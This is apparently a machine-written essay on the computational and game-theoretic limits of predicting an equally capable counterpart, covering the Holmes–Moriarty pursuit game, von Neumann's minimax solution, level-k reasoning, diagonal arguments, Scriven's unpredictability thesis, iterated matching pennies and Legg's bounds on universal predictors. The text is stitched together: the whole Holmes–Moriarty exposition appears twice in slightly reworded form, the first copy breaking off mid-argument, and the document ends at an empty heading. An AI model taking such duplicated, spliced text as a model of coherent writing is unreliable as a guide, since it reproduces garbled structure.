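# Computational limits on predicting a counterpart of equal or greater capability

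## Holmes, Moriarty and the regress of mutual prediction

Predicting another agent, here called the counterpart, means working out what it will choose before it chooses. If the counterpart is simple or slow, this may take only time and computing power. A counterpart that reasons as well as the predictor, or better, raises a difficulty that tides and eclipses do not, because it may be making a prediction too, and its choice may depend on what it expects. Since the 1920s, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about this difficulty. Some show that a prediction is impossible, others establish how much time, how much memory or how many random bits it requires, and a few concern agents that do better by being easy to predict. The subject draws on the theory of computation and on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on other people's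 choices.

The standard illustration comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's detective story "The Final Problem" (1893). Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him, and takes a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. As the train pulls out, Holmes sees Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Holmes must decide whether to get out there or ride on to Dover, and Moriarty must decide where to wait for him, each without knowing what the other has decided.

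In the story, Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train pass on its way to Dover. The economist Oskar Morgenstern asked in a 1928 book on economic forecasting what would have happened if Moriarty had been cleverer. Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, quotes the passage at length. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen Canterbury and stopped there. Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on the train, and Moriarty would have reacted again. Morgenstern wrote that with so much thinking, the two might never have acted at all, or the weaker mind might have surrendered at Victoria Station because the journey would have been unnecessary.

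More thinking would not have helped Holmes or Moriarty. If both men foresaw perfectly and acted on what they foresaw, Moriarty would go to whichever station Holmes picked, and Holmes would pick whichever station Moriarty did not. Their stations would have to be both the same and different, so the two men cannot both foresee perfectly and act on it. The chain "he thinks that I think that he thinks" has no natural last step, because at every step one of them has a reason to change his mind.

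Theories of general equilibrium, in which all markets clear at once, often credited traders with perfect foresight. In a 1935 essay, Morgenstern used the train example to argue that unlimited foresight and equilibrium are incompatible. He wrote that only "an arbitrary act" could break the chain of conjectures, and that the other party would then have to foresee that act as well. He had no solution to this paradox. By Sakai's account, the mathematician Eduard Čech then pointed him to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. Morgenstern and von Neumann met at Princeton, began to write together in 1940, and published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, with Holmes and Moriarty as one of its worked examples.

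### The solution of 1944

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned Moriarty a payoff for each of the four ways the pursuit can end. Carter (1988) reprints their table in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, so Holmes wants Moriarty's payoff to be as low as possible.

| | Holmes rides to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
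|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If the two meet on either platform, Holmes dies and Moriarty gains 100. If Holmes gets out at Canterbury while Moriarty continues to Dover, Holmes is alive but still in England, which counts as a draw. If Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, Holmes escapes and Moriarty loses 50.

If each man settles on one station, Moriarty can guarantee himself a payoff of at least 0 by going to Dover. Holmes cannot guarantee keeping Moriarty's payoff below 100, because Moriarty collects 100 if he guesses Holmes's station. Where the payoff falls between 0 and 100 depends on who predicts whom. These two figures are also the game's clairvoyant values, the payoffs when one player always knows the other's move in advance. Moriarty receives 100 if he has this foresight and 0 if Holmes has it.

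Von Neumann avoided the regress by letting the players choose at random. A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among actions with set probabilities, so a player who uses one does not know his own move until he has drawn it. Suppose Holmes rides to Dover with probability *p*. Moriarty's average payoff is 100*p* if he goes to Dover and −50*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 150*p*, if he stops at Canterbury. The first rises with *p* and the second falls. Holmes must plan for whichever is larger, so he does best where they are equal. Setting 100*p* = 100 − 150*p* gives *p* = 0.4 and an average payoff of 40. Now suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *q*. He averages 150*q* − 50 if Holmes rides to Dover and 100 − 100*q* if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. These are equal at *q* = 0.6, and the average is again 40.

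So Moriarty can guarantee himself 40 on average, and Holmes can keep him from getting more, which closes the gap between 0 and 100. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann presented in 1926 and published in 1928, shows that this gap closes in every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The highest average one player can secure with a mixed strategy equals the lowest average to which the other can limit him. This amount is called the value of the game. Émile Borel began writing about such games in 1921. When the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet claimed priority for him in 1953, von Neumann replied, as Carter recounts, that Borel had been unable to prove the theorem.

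Moriarty has a 48% chance of catching Holmes. Both go to Dover with probability 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and both stop at Canterbury with probability 0.4 × 0.6, also 24%. Holmes reaches the Continent in 16% of cases and escapes at Canterbury in 36%. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities gives the value of the game: 0.48 × 100 + 0.36 × 0 − 0.16 × 50 = 40.

Either man can secure the average payoff of 40 on his own, but the 48% chance of capture holds only if both use their mixtures. Against Holmes's 40/60 lottery, a Moriarty who always stopped at Canterbury would catch him 60% of the time. He would still average 40, because Holmes's escape by boat in the remaining cases would lower the average.

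Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* compares the solution with both men tossing fair coins, in which case Holmes dies half the time, two percentage points more often than under the solution. This comparison understates the solution's advantage. By the table's payoffs, Holmes actually does slightly better when both men toss coins, since Moriarty averages only 37.5. But Moriarty can exploit a fair coin. If he learns that Holmes will toss one, he can go to Dover every time and average 50.

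In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria, and they found his complete victory in the story somewhat misleading, since the odds favor Moriarty. Carter rightly finds the footnote extraordinary, because 48% is the chance of death before the journey, and any actual journey leaves Holmes either alive or dead. Conan Doyle's ending isn't misleading either. Each man makes the choice that the solution gives the higher probability, and that combination, at 36%, is the most likely of the four. Even the claim that the odds favor Moriarty depends on where the zero of the payoff scale is set. *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors* (Sakai, 2022) in effect subtracts 50 from every payoff, which leaves both players' optimal mixed strategies unchanged but makes the value of the game −10, in Holmes's favor.

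What the solution does for prediction is odd when one first sees it. Each man can work out the other's probabilities exactly, on paper, before the train leaves. He can even announce his own without loss. But he cannot work out the move. Moriarty's best guess is that Holmes will get out at Canterbury; he will be right 60% of the time, and acting on the guess will bring him the same average of 40 as not guessing at all. Holmes has what one may call strategic opacity: a given counterpart cannot predict his next move better than chance or equilibrium play allows. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone.)

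### Has the regress ended, or has an assumption cut it off?

Morgenstern's 1935 complaint seems to apply to his own 1944 book. Deciding to follow the 60/40 mixture is also a resolution, and each man would have to foresee that the other has made it. Accounts of the solution usually assume that both players know the equilibrium, which leaves open how they came to know it. If Holmes believes that Moriarty will play his part because Moriarty believes that Holmes will play his, the two men are back in the same chain of mutual prediction, which the solution ends only by stipulation.

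In a zero-sum game, Holmes does not need to know what Moriarty believes. His 40/60 lottery holds Moriarty to an expected payoff of 40, however capable Moriarty is. If Holmes simply chose a station, Moriarty could catch him by foreseeing the choice, but foreseeing the lottery gives Moriarty no advantage. Morgenstern had assumed that any resolution would fail once the other side foresaw it, and von Neumann's theorem shows that a lottery need not. The chain of conjectures can therefore continue indefinitely without changing what Holmes can secure. Holmes must still know the payoffs and keep the result of the draw secret.

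The reply justifies the lottery as insurance, and I doubt that it does more.

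## Holmes, Moriarty and the regress of mutual prediction

Predicting another agent means working out what it will choose before it chooses. If the agent is simple or slow, enough time and computing power may suffice. But unlike a tide or an eclipse, a counterpart that reasons as well as its predictor, or better, may be making a prediction too, and its choice may depend on what it expects. Since the 1920s, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about this difficulty. Some rule a prediction out, others establish the time, memory or random bits it requires, and a few concern agents that benefit from being easy to predict. The subject draws on the theory of computation and on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on other people's choices.

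The standard illustration comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's detective story "The Final Problem" (1893). Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent and escape Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him. As the train pulls out, Holmes sees Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Holmes must decide whether to get off there or go on to Dover, and Moriarty must decide where to wait for him, each without knowing what the other has decided.

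In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train pass on its way to Dover. In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had been cleverer. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen that Holmes would get off at Canterbury and stopped there too. Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on the train, and Moriarty would have reacted again. Morgenstern wrote that with so much thinking, the two might never have acted at all, or the weaker mind might have surrendered at Victoria Station because the journey had become unnecessary. Sakai (2021) quotes the passage at length in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*.

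More thinking would not have helped Holmes or Moriarty. If both men foresaw each other's choices perfectly and acted on them, Moriarty would go to whichever station Holmes picked, and Holmes would pick whichever station Moriarty did not. Their stations would have to be both the same and different, so no pair of choices is consistent with perfect foresight by both men. The reasoning "he thinks that I think that he thinks" has no natural last step, because at every step one man has a reason to change his mind.

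Morgenstern cared about this problem because economic theories of general equilibrium, in which all markets clear at once, often assumed that traders had perfect foresight. In a 1935 essay, he used the train example to argue that unlimited foresight and equilibrium are incompatible. He wrote that only "an arbitrary act" could break the chain of conjectures, and that the other party would then have to foresee that act as well. He had no solution to this paradox. By Sakai's account, the mathematician Eduard Čech then pointed him to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. Morgenstern and von Neumann later talked at Princeton, began to write together in 1940, and published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, with Holmes and Moriarty as one of its worked examples.

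### The solution of 1944

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned a number to each of the four ways the pursuit can end, in a table that Carter (1988) reprints in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. The numbers are Moriarty's payoffs. Holmes wants them as low as possible because the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

| | Holmes rides to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
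|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If the two men get off at the same station, Holmes dies and Moriarty gains 100. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty continues to Dover, Holmes is alive but still in England, which counts as a draw. If Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, Holmes escapes and Moriarty loses 50.

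If each man settles on one station, Moriarty can guarantee himself at least 0 by going to Dover. Holmes has no similar protection, because Moriarty collects 100 if he guesses Holmes's station, whichever it is. These two figures are also the game's clairvoyant values, which are Moriarty's payoffs when one player always knows the other's move in advance. He gets 100 if he has the foresight and 0 if Holmes has it. Where the payoff falls between these values depends on who predicts whom.

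Von Neumann's solution was to let the players choose at random. A mixed strategy picks among actions with set probabilities, so a player who uses one does not know his own move until he has drawn it. Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability *p*. Moriarty's average payoff is 100*p* if he goes to Dover and −50*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 150*p*, if he stops at Canterbury. Moriarty can choose whichever is larger. Since the first rises with *p* and the second falls, Holmes does best by making them equal. Setting 100*p* = 100 − 150*p* gives *p* = 0.4 and an average payoff to Moriarty of 40. Now suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *q*. He averages 150*q* − 50 if Holmes goes to Dover and 100 − 100*q* if Holmes stops at Canterbury. These are equal at *q* = 0.6, where his average payoff is again 40.

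So Moriarty can guarantee himself 40 on average, and Holmes can keep him from getting more, which closes the gap between 0 and 100. By the minimax theorem, which von Neumann presented in 1926 and published in 1928, mixed strategies close this gap in every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The most that one player can secure on average equals the least to which the other can hold him, and this number is called the value of the game. Émile Borel had begun writing about such games in 1921. When the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet claimed priority for him in 1953, von Neumann answered, as Carter recounts, that Borel had been unable to prove the theorem.

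Moriarty catches Holmes with probability 48%. Both go to Dover in 24% of cases (0.6 × 0.4), and both stop at Canterbury in another 24% (0.4 × 0.6). Holmes reaches the Continent in 16% of cases and escapes at Canterbury in the remaining 36%. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities gives the value of the game, 0.48 × 100 + 0.36 × 0 − 0.16 × 50 = 40.

Either man can secure the 40 alone, but the 48% holds only if both use their mixtures. Against Holmes's 40/60 lottery, a Moriarty who always stopped at Canterbury would catch him 60% of the time but still average 40, because Holmes would escape by boat the rest of the time.

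Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* compares the solution with a case in which each man tosses a fair coin. Holmes then dies half the time, two percentage points more often than under the solution. By the table's payoffs he still does slightly better with the coins, since Moriarty averages only 37.5. But if Moriarty learns that Holmes will toss a coin, he can exploit this by going to Dover every time, which raises his average to 50.

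In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria, and they found his complete victory in the story somewhat misleading, since the odds favor Moriarty. Carter finds the footnote extraordinary, and he is right that the figure describes Holmes's prospects before the journey, since any actual journey leaves him either alive or dead. Conan Doyle's ending is consistent with the solution. Each man does what the solution makes more likely for him, and that combination, at 36%, is the most likely of the four. The claim that the odds favor Moriarty also depends on where the zero of the payoff scale is set. *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors* (Sakai, 2022) in effect subtracts 50 from every entry in the table, which leaves both mixed strategies unchanged but makes the value −10, in Holmes's favor.

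For prediction the upshot is odd. Each man can work out the other's probabilities exactly, on paper, before the train leaves. He can even announce his own without loss. But he cannot work out the move. Moriarty's best guess is that Holmes will get out at Canterbury; he will be right 60% of the time, and acting on the guess will bring him the same average of 40 as going to Dover. Holmes has what one may call strategic opacity: a given counterpart cannot predict his next move better than chance or equilibrium play allows. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone.)

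### Has the regress ended, or has an assumption cut it off?

Morgenstern's 1935 complaint seems to apply to his own 1944 book, because following the 60/40 mixture is also a resolution, and each man would have to foresee that the other has made it. Accounts of the solution usually assume that both players know the equilibrium, which raises the question of how they came to know it. If Holmes believes that Moriarty will play his part because Moriarty believes that Holmes will play his, they are back in the same chain of mutual prediction, which has only been declared finished.

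In a zero-sum game, Holmes does not need to know what Moriarty believes. His 40/60 lottery between the stations holds Moriarty to an expected payoff of 40, however capable Moriarty is. Moriarty can catch Holmes if he foresees the station, but knowing the odds of the lottery does not help him. Morgenstern had assumed that any resolution would fail once the other side foresaw it, and von Neumann's theorem shows that this is not true of zero-sum games. Further rounds of mutual prediction therefore do not change what Holmes can secure. He does have to know the payoffs and keep the result of the draw secret.

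This makes the lottery good insurance, but it is a weaker account of what two clever men will actually do. If Holmes is convinced that Moriarty will play 60/40, he loses 40 on average at either station and has no reason to mix them in any particular proportion. If he thinks Moriarty is more than 60% likely to go to Dover, he does better to get out at Canterbury for certain, but then he is trying to outguess Moriarty again. A player can therefore avoid having to predict his counterpart by accepting a known average payoff, but the theorem gives him no reason to ignore evidence about that counterpart. Outside zero-sum games, this reply mostly fails, because an equilibrium strategy carries no such guarantee and the players need some ground for expecting each other to follow it.

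Sakai has a different objection. He cannot imagine either man drawing lots in a one-time struggle to the death, and he sides with Conan Doyle. This is partly a matter of taste, but the serious objection is that a single game has no repeated plays over which a lottery could average out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their theory of expected utility to cover random payoffs of this kind. In that theory, a consistent chooser ranks even a single gamble by the average of its payoffs, so anyone who accepts the theory has a reason to draw lots even once. Holmes could do this by glancing at the second hand of his watch and choosing Dover if it is in the first 24 seconds of the minute, which gives Dover its 40% chance.

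### Matching pennies

The pursuit is a lopsided version of matching pennies, a game in which two players, a predictor and an evader, each show heads or tails. The predictor wins a penny from the evader if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Either player could win every round by foreseeing the other's coin. A player who always shows the same side can guarantee no better than −1 per round, but one who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability guarantees an average of 0, which is the value of the game.

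Raising the payoff for a match on heads can make the predictor show heads less often, which few people guess. Sakai works through a variant from the 1944 book in which a match on heads pays double. In the solution, both players show heads only two times in five, and the value of the game rises to 1/5. The evader shows heads less often because it has more to lose there, and the predictor has to follow.

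In the plain version of the game, it is easy to distinguish three things one might want to predict: a move, a strategy and a result. The move is the coin the evader shows this round. The strategy is the rule that produces the coin, here a half-and-half lottery. The result is the payoff, here an average of 0. When both players are good, anyone who can do the arithmetic can predict the strategy and the average result, but nobody can predict the move. If the counterpart uses no randomness, a full description of its strategy fixes every move in advance, but the predictor still has to compute the move, which may take longer than the time available.

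### Levels of reasoning

Real players do not reason forever, so a finite version of the regress describes them better. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the train chase, a level-0 Holmes rides to Dover because the boat is there. A level-1 Moriarty goes to Dover to meet him. A level-2 Holmes gets out at Canterbury, a level-3 Moriarty stops there, and a level-4 Holmes goes on to Dover, after which the pattern repeats. Conan Doyle's Moriarty reasons at level 1 and his Holmes at level 2. Holmes seems to know this. In a line from the story quoted in Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot*, he says it would have been a master stroke had Moriarty "deduced what I would deduce and acted accordingly", which would have been level-3 reasoning.

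A player who reasons further than his opponent can still lose. A level-5 Moriarty goes to Dover and misses a level-2 Holmes because he overestimates how far Holmes has reasoned. Edgar Allan Poe described the same problem in "The Purloined Letter" (1844), where a schoolboy wins all the marbles in his school at "even and odd", a version of matching pennies played with marbles. When a simpleton holds an even number in the first round, the schoolboy guesses wrong. He reckons that the simpleton has just enough cunning to switch, so he guesses odd in the second round and wins. Against a slightly sharper boy, who would think of switching but reject it as too obvious, he guesses even. He wins by judging how far the other boy will reason and going one step further.

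Sakai takes Poe's schoolboy as a challenge to the equilibrium solution, since players of unequal wits do not break even. A weaker player who follows a pattern can indeed lose, but any of the schoolboy's opponents could have stopped losing, on average, by tossing a coin before each round, which would have made his insight useless. Level reasoning concerns how to beat a counterpart whose depth of reasoning one can judge, while the minimax solution gives what a player can secure without judging it. Two players who judge depth equally well have no difference in skill to exploit. Experimenters have since measured how many steps of reasoning people take.

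### Players as machines

A reasoner may stop at level 2 or 3 for lack of time or memory. Proving anything about such limits requires a definition of a player, and the theory mostly models players as one of two kinds of machine.

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard model of a computer program. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves to a neighboring cell and enters a new internal state, or it halts. Given enough steps, it can compute anything an ordinary computer can. It may also run forever. Its running time is the number of steps before it halts, usually given as a function of the length *n* of its input. On an input of 100 symbols, a machine that needs *n*² steps finishes after 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, too many to carry out in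 practice.

A finite automaton is weaker than a Turing machine and has no tape. Its only memory is a fixed number of internal states, and that number is its size. Its move depends only on its current state, and the counterpart's move determines which state comes next. In repeated matching pennies, a player who always shows the side the counterpart showed last is a two-state automaton.

Both machines, as described, are deterministic, so they make the same moves whenever they start in the same state and receive the same input. To play a mixed strategy, either machine needs random bits, and anyone who can see those bits can predict its move.

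## Why no predictor can succeed against every counterpart

Holmes and Moriarty improvise when they reason about each other. A program that took a complete description of any player and output that player's move would let Moriarty win every round of matching pennies, but no such program exists. For any proposed program P, one can write a player E, for evader, about which P is wrong. E is itself a program and works in three steps.

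1. E produces a copy of its own text. (A programmer can always arrange this, by a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938.)
2. E runs P on that text.
3. If P outputs heads, E shows tails. If P outputs tails, E shows heads.

P's output is wrong even though P had a complete and correct description of E. The only other possibility is that P runs forever on E's text, in which case E never moves and P predicts nothing. Modifying P to detect evaders and reverse its output for them does not fix this, because the modified program also has a final output, and an evader that runs the modified program will do the opposite.

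Mathematicians call this method diagonalization. Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. He formed a new sequence by changing the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place. In 1936 Turing used the same method on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a program H could decide this, one could write a second program that runs H on the second program's own text, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about the second program, so H cannot exist. The second program is the matching-pennies evader with halting and looping in place of heads and tails.

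For every predictor P there is a counterpart E that defeats it, but E depends on P. Other programs can still predict E. A program that runs P on E's text and reverses the result is right about E every time. For a single toss, one of the two programs "always heads" and "always tails" predicts E correctly.

### What the evader needs

E can obtain the prediction, has time to act on it, and acts to defeat it. A real counterpart may lack any of these advantages. The philosopher Michael Scriven claimed all three for human beings. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he imagined a rational chooser who wants above all to falsify predictions about himself, has the same information as the predictor, and can draw conclusions from it before he must choose. Whatever the information implies about his choice, he will work it out and do something else. So the information implies either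 a false prediction or none.

The Encyclopedia.com article *self prediction* suggests keeping the prediction from the evader by making it in a dungeon or on a distant planet, from which no word can reach him in time. That works against an evader who has to be told the prediction, but Scriven's evader reconstructs it for himself, so the predictor must hide something on which it depends, such as data or a method. Scriven concedes that an evader who is mistaken about the predictor's data can be easy to predict. He adds that a predictor with secret data should save it for a large gain, because acting on it reveals it.

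Many people have no motive to avoid being predicted, and Scriven grants that the argument does not apply to them. He defines a person as having this motive if surprising the predictor is worth more to them than the difference between their best and worst options when the predictor foresees the choice. Holmes easily meets this condition, since he dies at either station if Moriarty is waiting there. Someone choosing between a good job and a terrible one usually does not meet it.

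A determinist may still object that if the predictor knew everything about a man, the man would have to do as predicted, whatever he wanted. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. Someone announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Even if the announcer guesses blindly, each guess has a one-in-two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the odds are 1,023 to 1 that at least one guess matched and Scriven defied it. Even a lamp can defy predictions this way if it is wired to turn off when it receives the prediction "on" and on when it receives "off".

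### The dispute over time

Scriven went further than claiming that each predictor has an evader. He held that human choice under these conditions is unpredictable in principle, even for a predictor with perfect knowledge, and more thoroughly so than a coin toss. A predictor still has one chance in *n* of being right about an evader who picks at random among *n* options. The evader can remove that chance by duplicating the prediction and then doing something else, which Scriven calculated is worth an extra *u*/*n* to the evader, where *u* is the value of surprise.

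The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a hidden premise. In their 1966 reply, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that the predictor's failure is interesting only if he had enough time and computing power to finish his calculation. The evader must have enough to finish as well, or he cannot violate the prediction. But the amount each of them needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose that each can reproduce the other's calculation only by taking at least one step more than the other takes. If the predictor takes a million steps, the evader needs a million and one, and then the predictor needs a million and two. No pair of numbers satisfies both. (The true cost of simulating another program is higher than one extra step.)

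If the predictor finishes his calculation and the evader does not, the evader never learns the prediction, and it comes true. If the predictor cannot finish, he has to guess. Lewis and Richardson trace Scriven's mistake to an ambiguity in the sentence "both can do enough calculation to finish". Against any given evader, some predictor can do enough calculation to finish, and the same is true of evaders against any given predictor. It does not follow that there is a pair in which both can do enough against each other.

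Lewis and Richardson also consider an unlimited evader, who delays his choice until he has either duplicated the prediction or established that the predictor cannot finish. But if evaders can be unlimited, predictors can be too. If both are unlimited, neither can finish, because the other would then finish too and the contradiction would return. Both would have to calculate forever, which they deny is possible even in principle.

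Scriven's critics are right to reject the premise that both sides can finish their calculations. If both finished, a prediction that perfect knowledge and perfect calculation had made correct would also be false, so the premise is contradictory, not just unsupported. Scriven's argument does show that each predictor has some counterpart that evades it, but not that any one counterpart evades every predictor. His favorite comparison, Gödel's theorem, supports this weaker claim. The theorem shows that every sufficiently rich and consistent formal system, however one strengthens it, leaves some formula unprovable. As Scriven stresses, it does not supply one formula that is unprovable in all systems.

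Scriven also made the smaller point, which still holds, that an evader with *n* options can be sure of falsifying at most *n* − 1 predictors at once, since *n* predictors can cover all the options between them. In matching pennies, where *n* is 2, one of two predictors who disagree will always be right, though nobody can tell beforehand which.

### Iterated matching pennies

Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, trace the problem to Scriven and formalize it as a game. A predictor and an evader play matching pennies for infinitely many rounds, and each player's payoff is the share of rounds it wins in the long run. Before each round, both see which earlier rounds were matches. A strategy is a program that turns this record into heads or tails. Each player may pick its program at random before play starts, but the program itself is deterministic.

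This last rule excludes the solution that saved Holmes. Tossing a fair coin in every round amounts to picking one infinite sequence from all possible sequences, each equally likely. There are too few programs to generate all of these sequences, because programs can be listed as 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Cantor's argument shows that no such list can include every sequence.

Suppose first that both sides must use programs that always halt. The evader draws its program from a numbered list of all such programs, with any probabilities. Since these add up to 1, some finite stretch at the start of the list, say the first thousand programs, carries at least 99% of the probability. The predictor stores those thousand in its own code. It runs program 0 on the record and copies the output until it makes an error, then switches to program 1, and so on. If the evader drew program 600, the predictor errs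 at most 600 times, because it makes no errors after reaching that program. A finite number of errors doesn't change the long-run average in an infinite game, so the predictor wins at least 99% of rounds on average, and storing more programs can bring this arbitrarily close to 100%.

The evader can do the same to the predictor. It stores the predictor's likely programs, runs the current one, and outputs the opposite of its prediction. Each side can therefore win nearly every round if it knows how the other draws its program. The game has no equilibrium, because both sides would have to win nearly every round in one, and their shares of the wins add up to 1. Brand and Dowe compare it to a game won by whoever names the highest number.

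If programs may run forever, one fixed predictor can defeat every evader without knowing how the evader draws its program. A program shows heads if it halts and accepts the record, and tails otherwise. Logicians call the sets of records that such programs accept recursively enumerable. The predictor works through a numbered list of all programs, running the current one on the record and moving to the next after each error. If the evader's program is number *x*, the predictor errs at most *x* times. When the evader's program runs forever, so does the predictor's simulation of it, and both show tails.

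The evader cannot use this trick in reverse. The predictor can copy an endless run by running forever too, but to differ from the predictor, the evader would have to halt exactly when the predictor's program runs forever, and a program that could do this would solve the halting problem. If the programs always halt, reversing an output is easy, but no program can generate a complete list of the always-halting programs, because one could then diagonalize against the list. Each side has to use a finite list, and to choose a good one it needs to know what the other is likely to play.

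This does not give predictors a practical advantage, because nobody could referee the second game. A referee cannot establish by waiting that a program never halts. The predictor's victory also depends on how the rules count a run that never halts. If the evader shows tails when its program accepts and heads otherwise, while the predictor keeps the old rule, Brand and Dowe's results imply that the evader wins by copying.

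It also matters that the evader reacts. If the evader keeps this reversed rule but fixes its whole sequence of moves in advance, the predictor can win by counting how many programs halt. In a single round, it can test whether at least *k* programs in a batch ever halt by running them all at once and stopping when *k* have halted. Its own move in that round then records the answer. With *m* such rounds, it can find the exact number that halt in a batch of 2ᵐ − 1. It then runs the batch until that many have halted, and this establishes that the rest never will. Ten such rounds settle 1,023 moves. Because the predictor sees only matches and mismatches, it has to guess a few moves to get started, but with random bits it can repeat the guesses until, with probability 1, they are right.

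### How large a predictor must be

The stored list in the always-halting game suggests that a predictor must be larger to predict a wider range of counterparts. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg made this precise for a simpler task. A program generates an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor sees the sequence so far and must name the next digit. The predictor succeeds if it eventually stops making errors. Legg gives it unlimited time, memory and data.

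For any predictor, a program at most a few lines longer than the predictor can generate a binary sequence on which every prediction fails. At each step, starting from an empty record, the program runs the predictor on the digits so far and outputs the opposite of the predicted digit. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so the predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n* or more. Randomizing does not help, because the program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and output the less likely digit, so the predictor is right no more than about half the time.

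This bound is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor of complexity *n* plus a logarithmic term that learns all these sequences. It stores one number, the count of programs of length up to *n* whose output never ends. It runs all the programs of that length side by side until that many have produced enough digits, then follows one whose output matches the digits seen so far. No general method computes the stored number, so Legg proves that such predictors exist but does not show how to find them. Past a certain *n*, which he puts on the order of 1,000, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all these sequences. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find one and output the predictor, which would then have a shorter description than the bound allows.

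Simple predictors can still learn some complex sequences. One that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that ends in 0s, however complex its beginning. Legg also shows that a single small predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th digit some program computes in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large *n*. The sequences that require a huge predictor are so slow to compute that no real counterpart could play them for long. The bound therefore restricts what a universal predictor could be, but it hardly applies when the counterpart must move by a deadline and the predictor has none.

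### Knowing a strategy without knowing the best reply

Ken Binmore applied the diagonal argument to game theory in "Modeling Rational Players" (1987). He treated players as Turing machines that receive each other's descriptions, and argued that no machine can be perfectly rational if perfect rationality requires predicting every possible opponent. Later work found a difficulty that remains even when the opponent's strategy is known.

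In some repeated games, a Turing machine can play strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best reply. Vicki Knoblauch showed this in 1994 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects in every round. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in that round whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) proved the same result for a large class of games in which later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. If the opponent is a finite automaton, some finite automaton is a best reply to it. But Nachbar and Zame observe that there may be no automaton that can find this reply, although a Turing machine always can.

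A construction for the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player wants to maximize its long-run average payoff. The known strategy, S, starts by cooperating. As it plays, it runs program *n* on input *n*, for more and more values of *n* and for more and more steps. If it ever finds that program *n* has halted and output the move the other player made in round *n*, it defects forever.

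Any player whose moves come from a program falls into this trap. As long as S cooperates, some program, say number *k*, computes the player's move in round *n* from *n*. In round *k*, the player therefore makes the move that program *k* outputs on input *k*. S eventually detects this, and the player's average drops to at most 1. There is a sequence of moves that avoids the trap in every round and would average at least 3, but no program generates it.

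S's next move is easy to compute from its text and the record so far. But no program can work out in every round which move to make in return, because that depends on whether S's condition for punishing that program will ever be met.

When later payoffs count for less, a player without a computable best response can lose very little payoff. It can search the consequences of its moves far enough ahead that whatever comes afterwards hardly matters, and so get within any fixed distance of the best payoff. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) also considers the objection that players may have no reason to use a strategy like S. It treats such a strategy as valuable only if it belongs to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan remains a best response after every possible history. For players who care about long-run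 averages, *A complete characterization of infinitely repeated two-player games having computable strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2023) identifies exactly which two-player games contain computable strategies without computable best responses. Earlier proofs had covered particular games, or classes of games under conditions that might have been stricter than necessary.

### Limits that do not depend on computation

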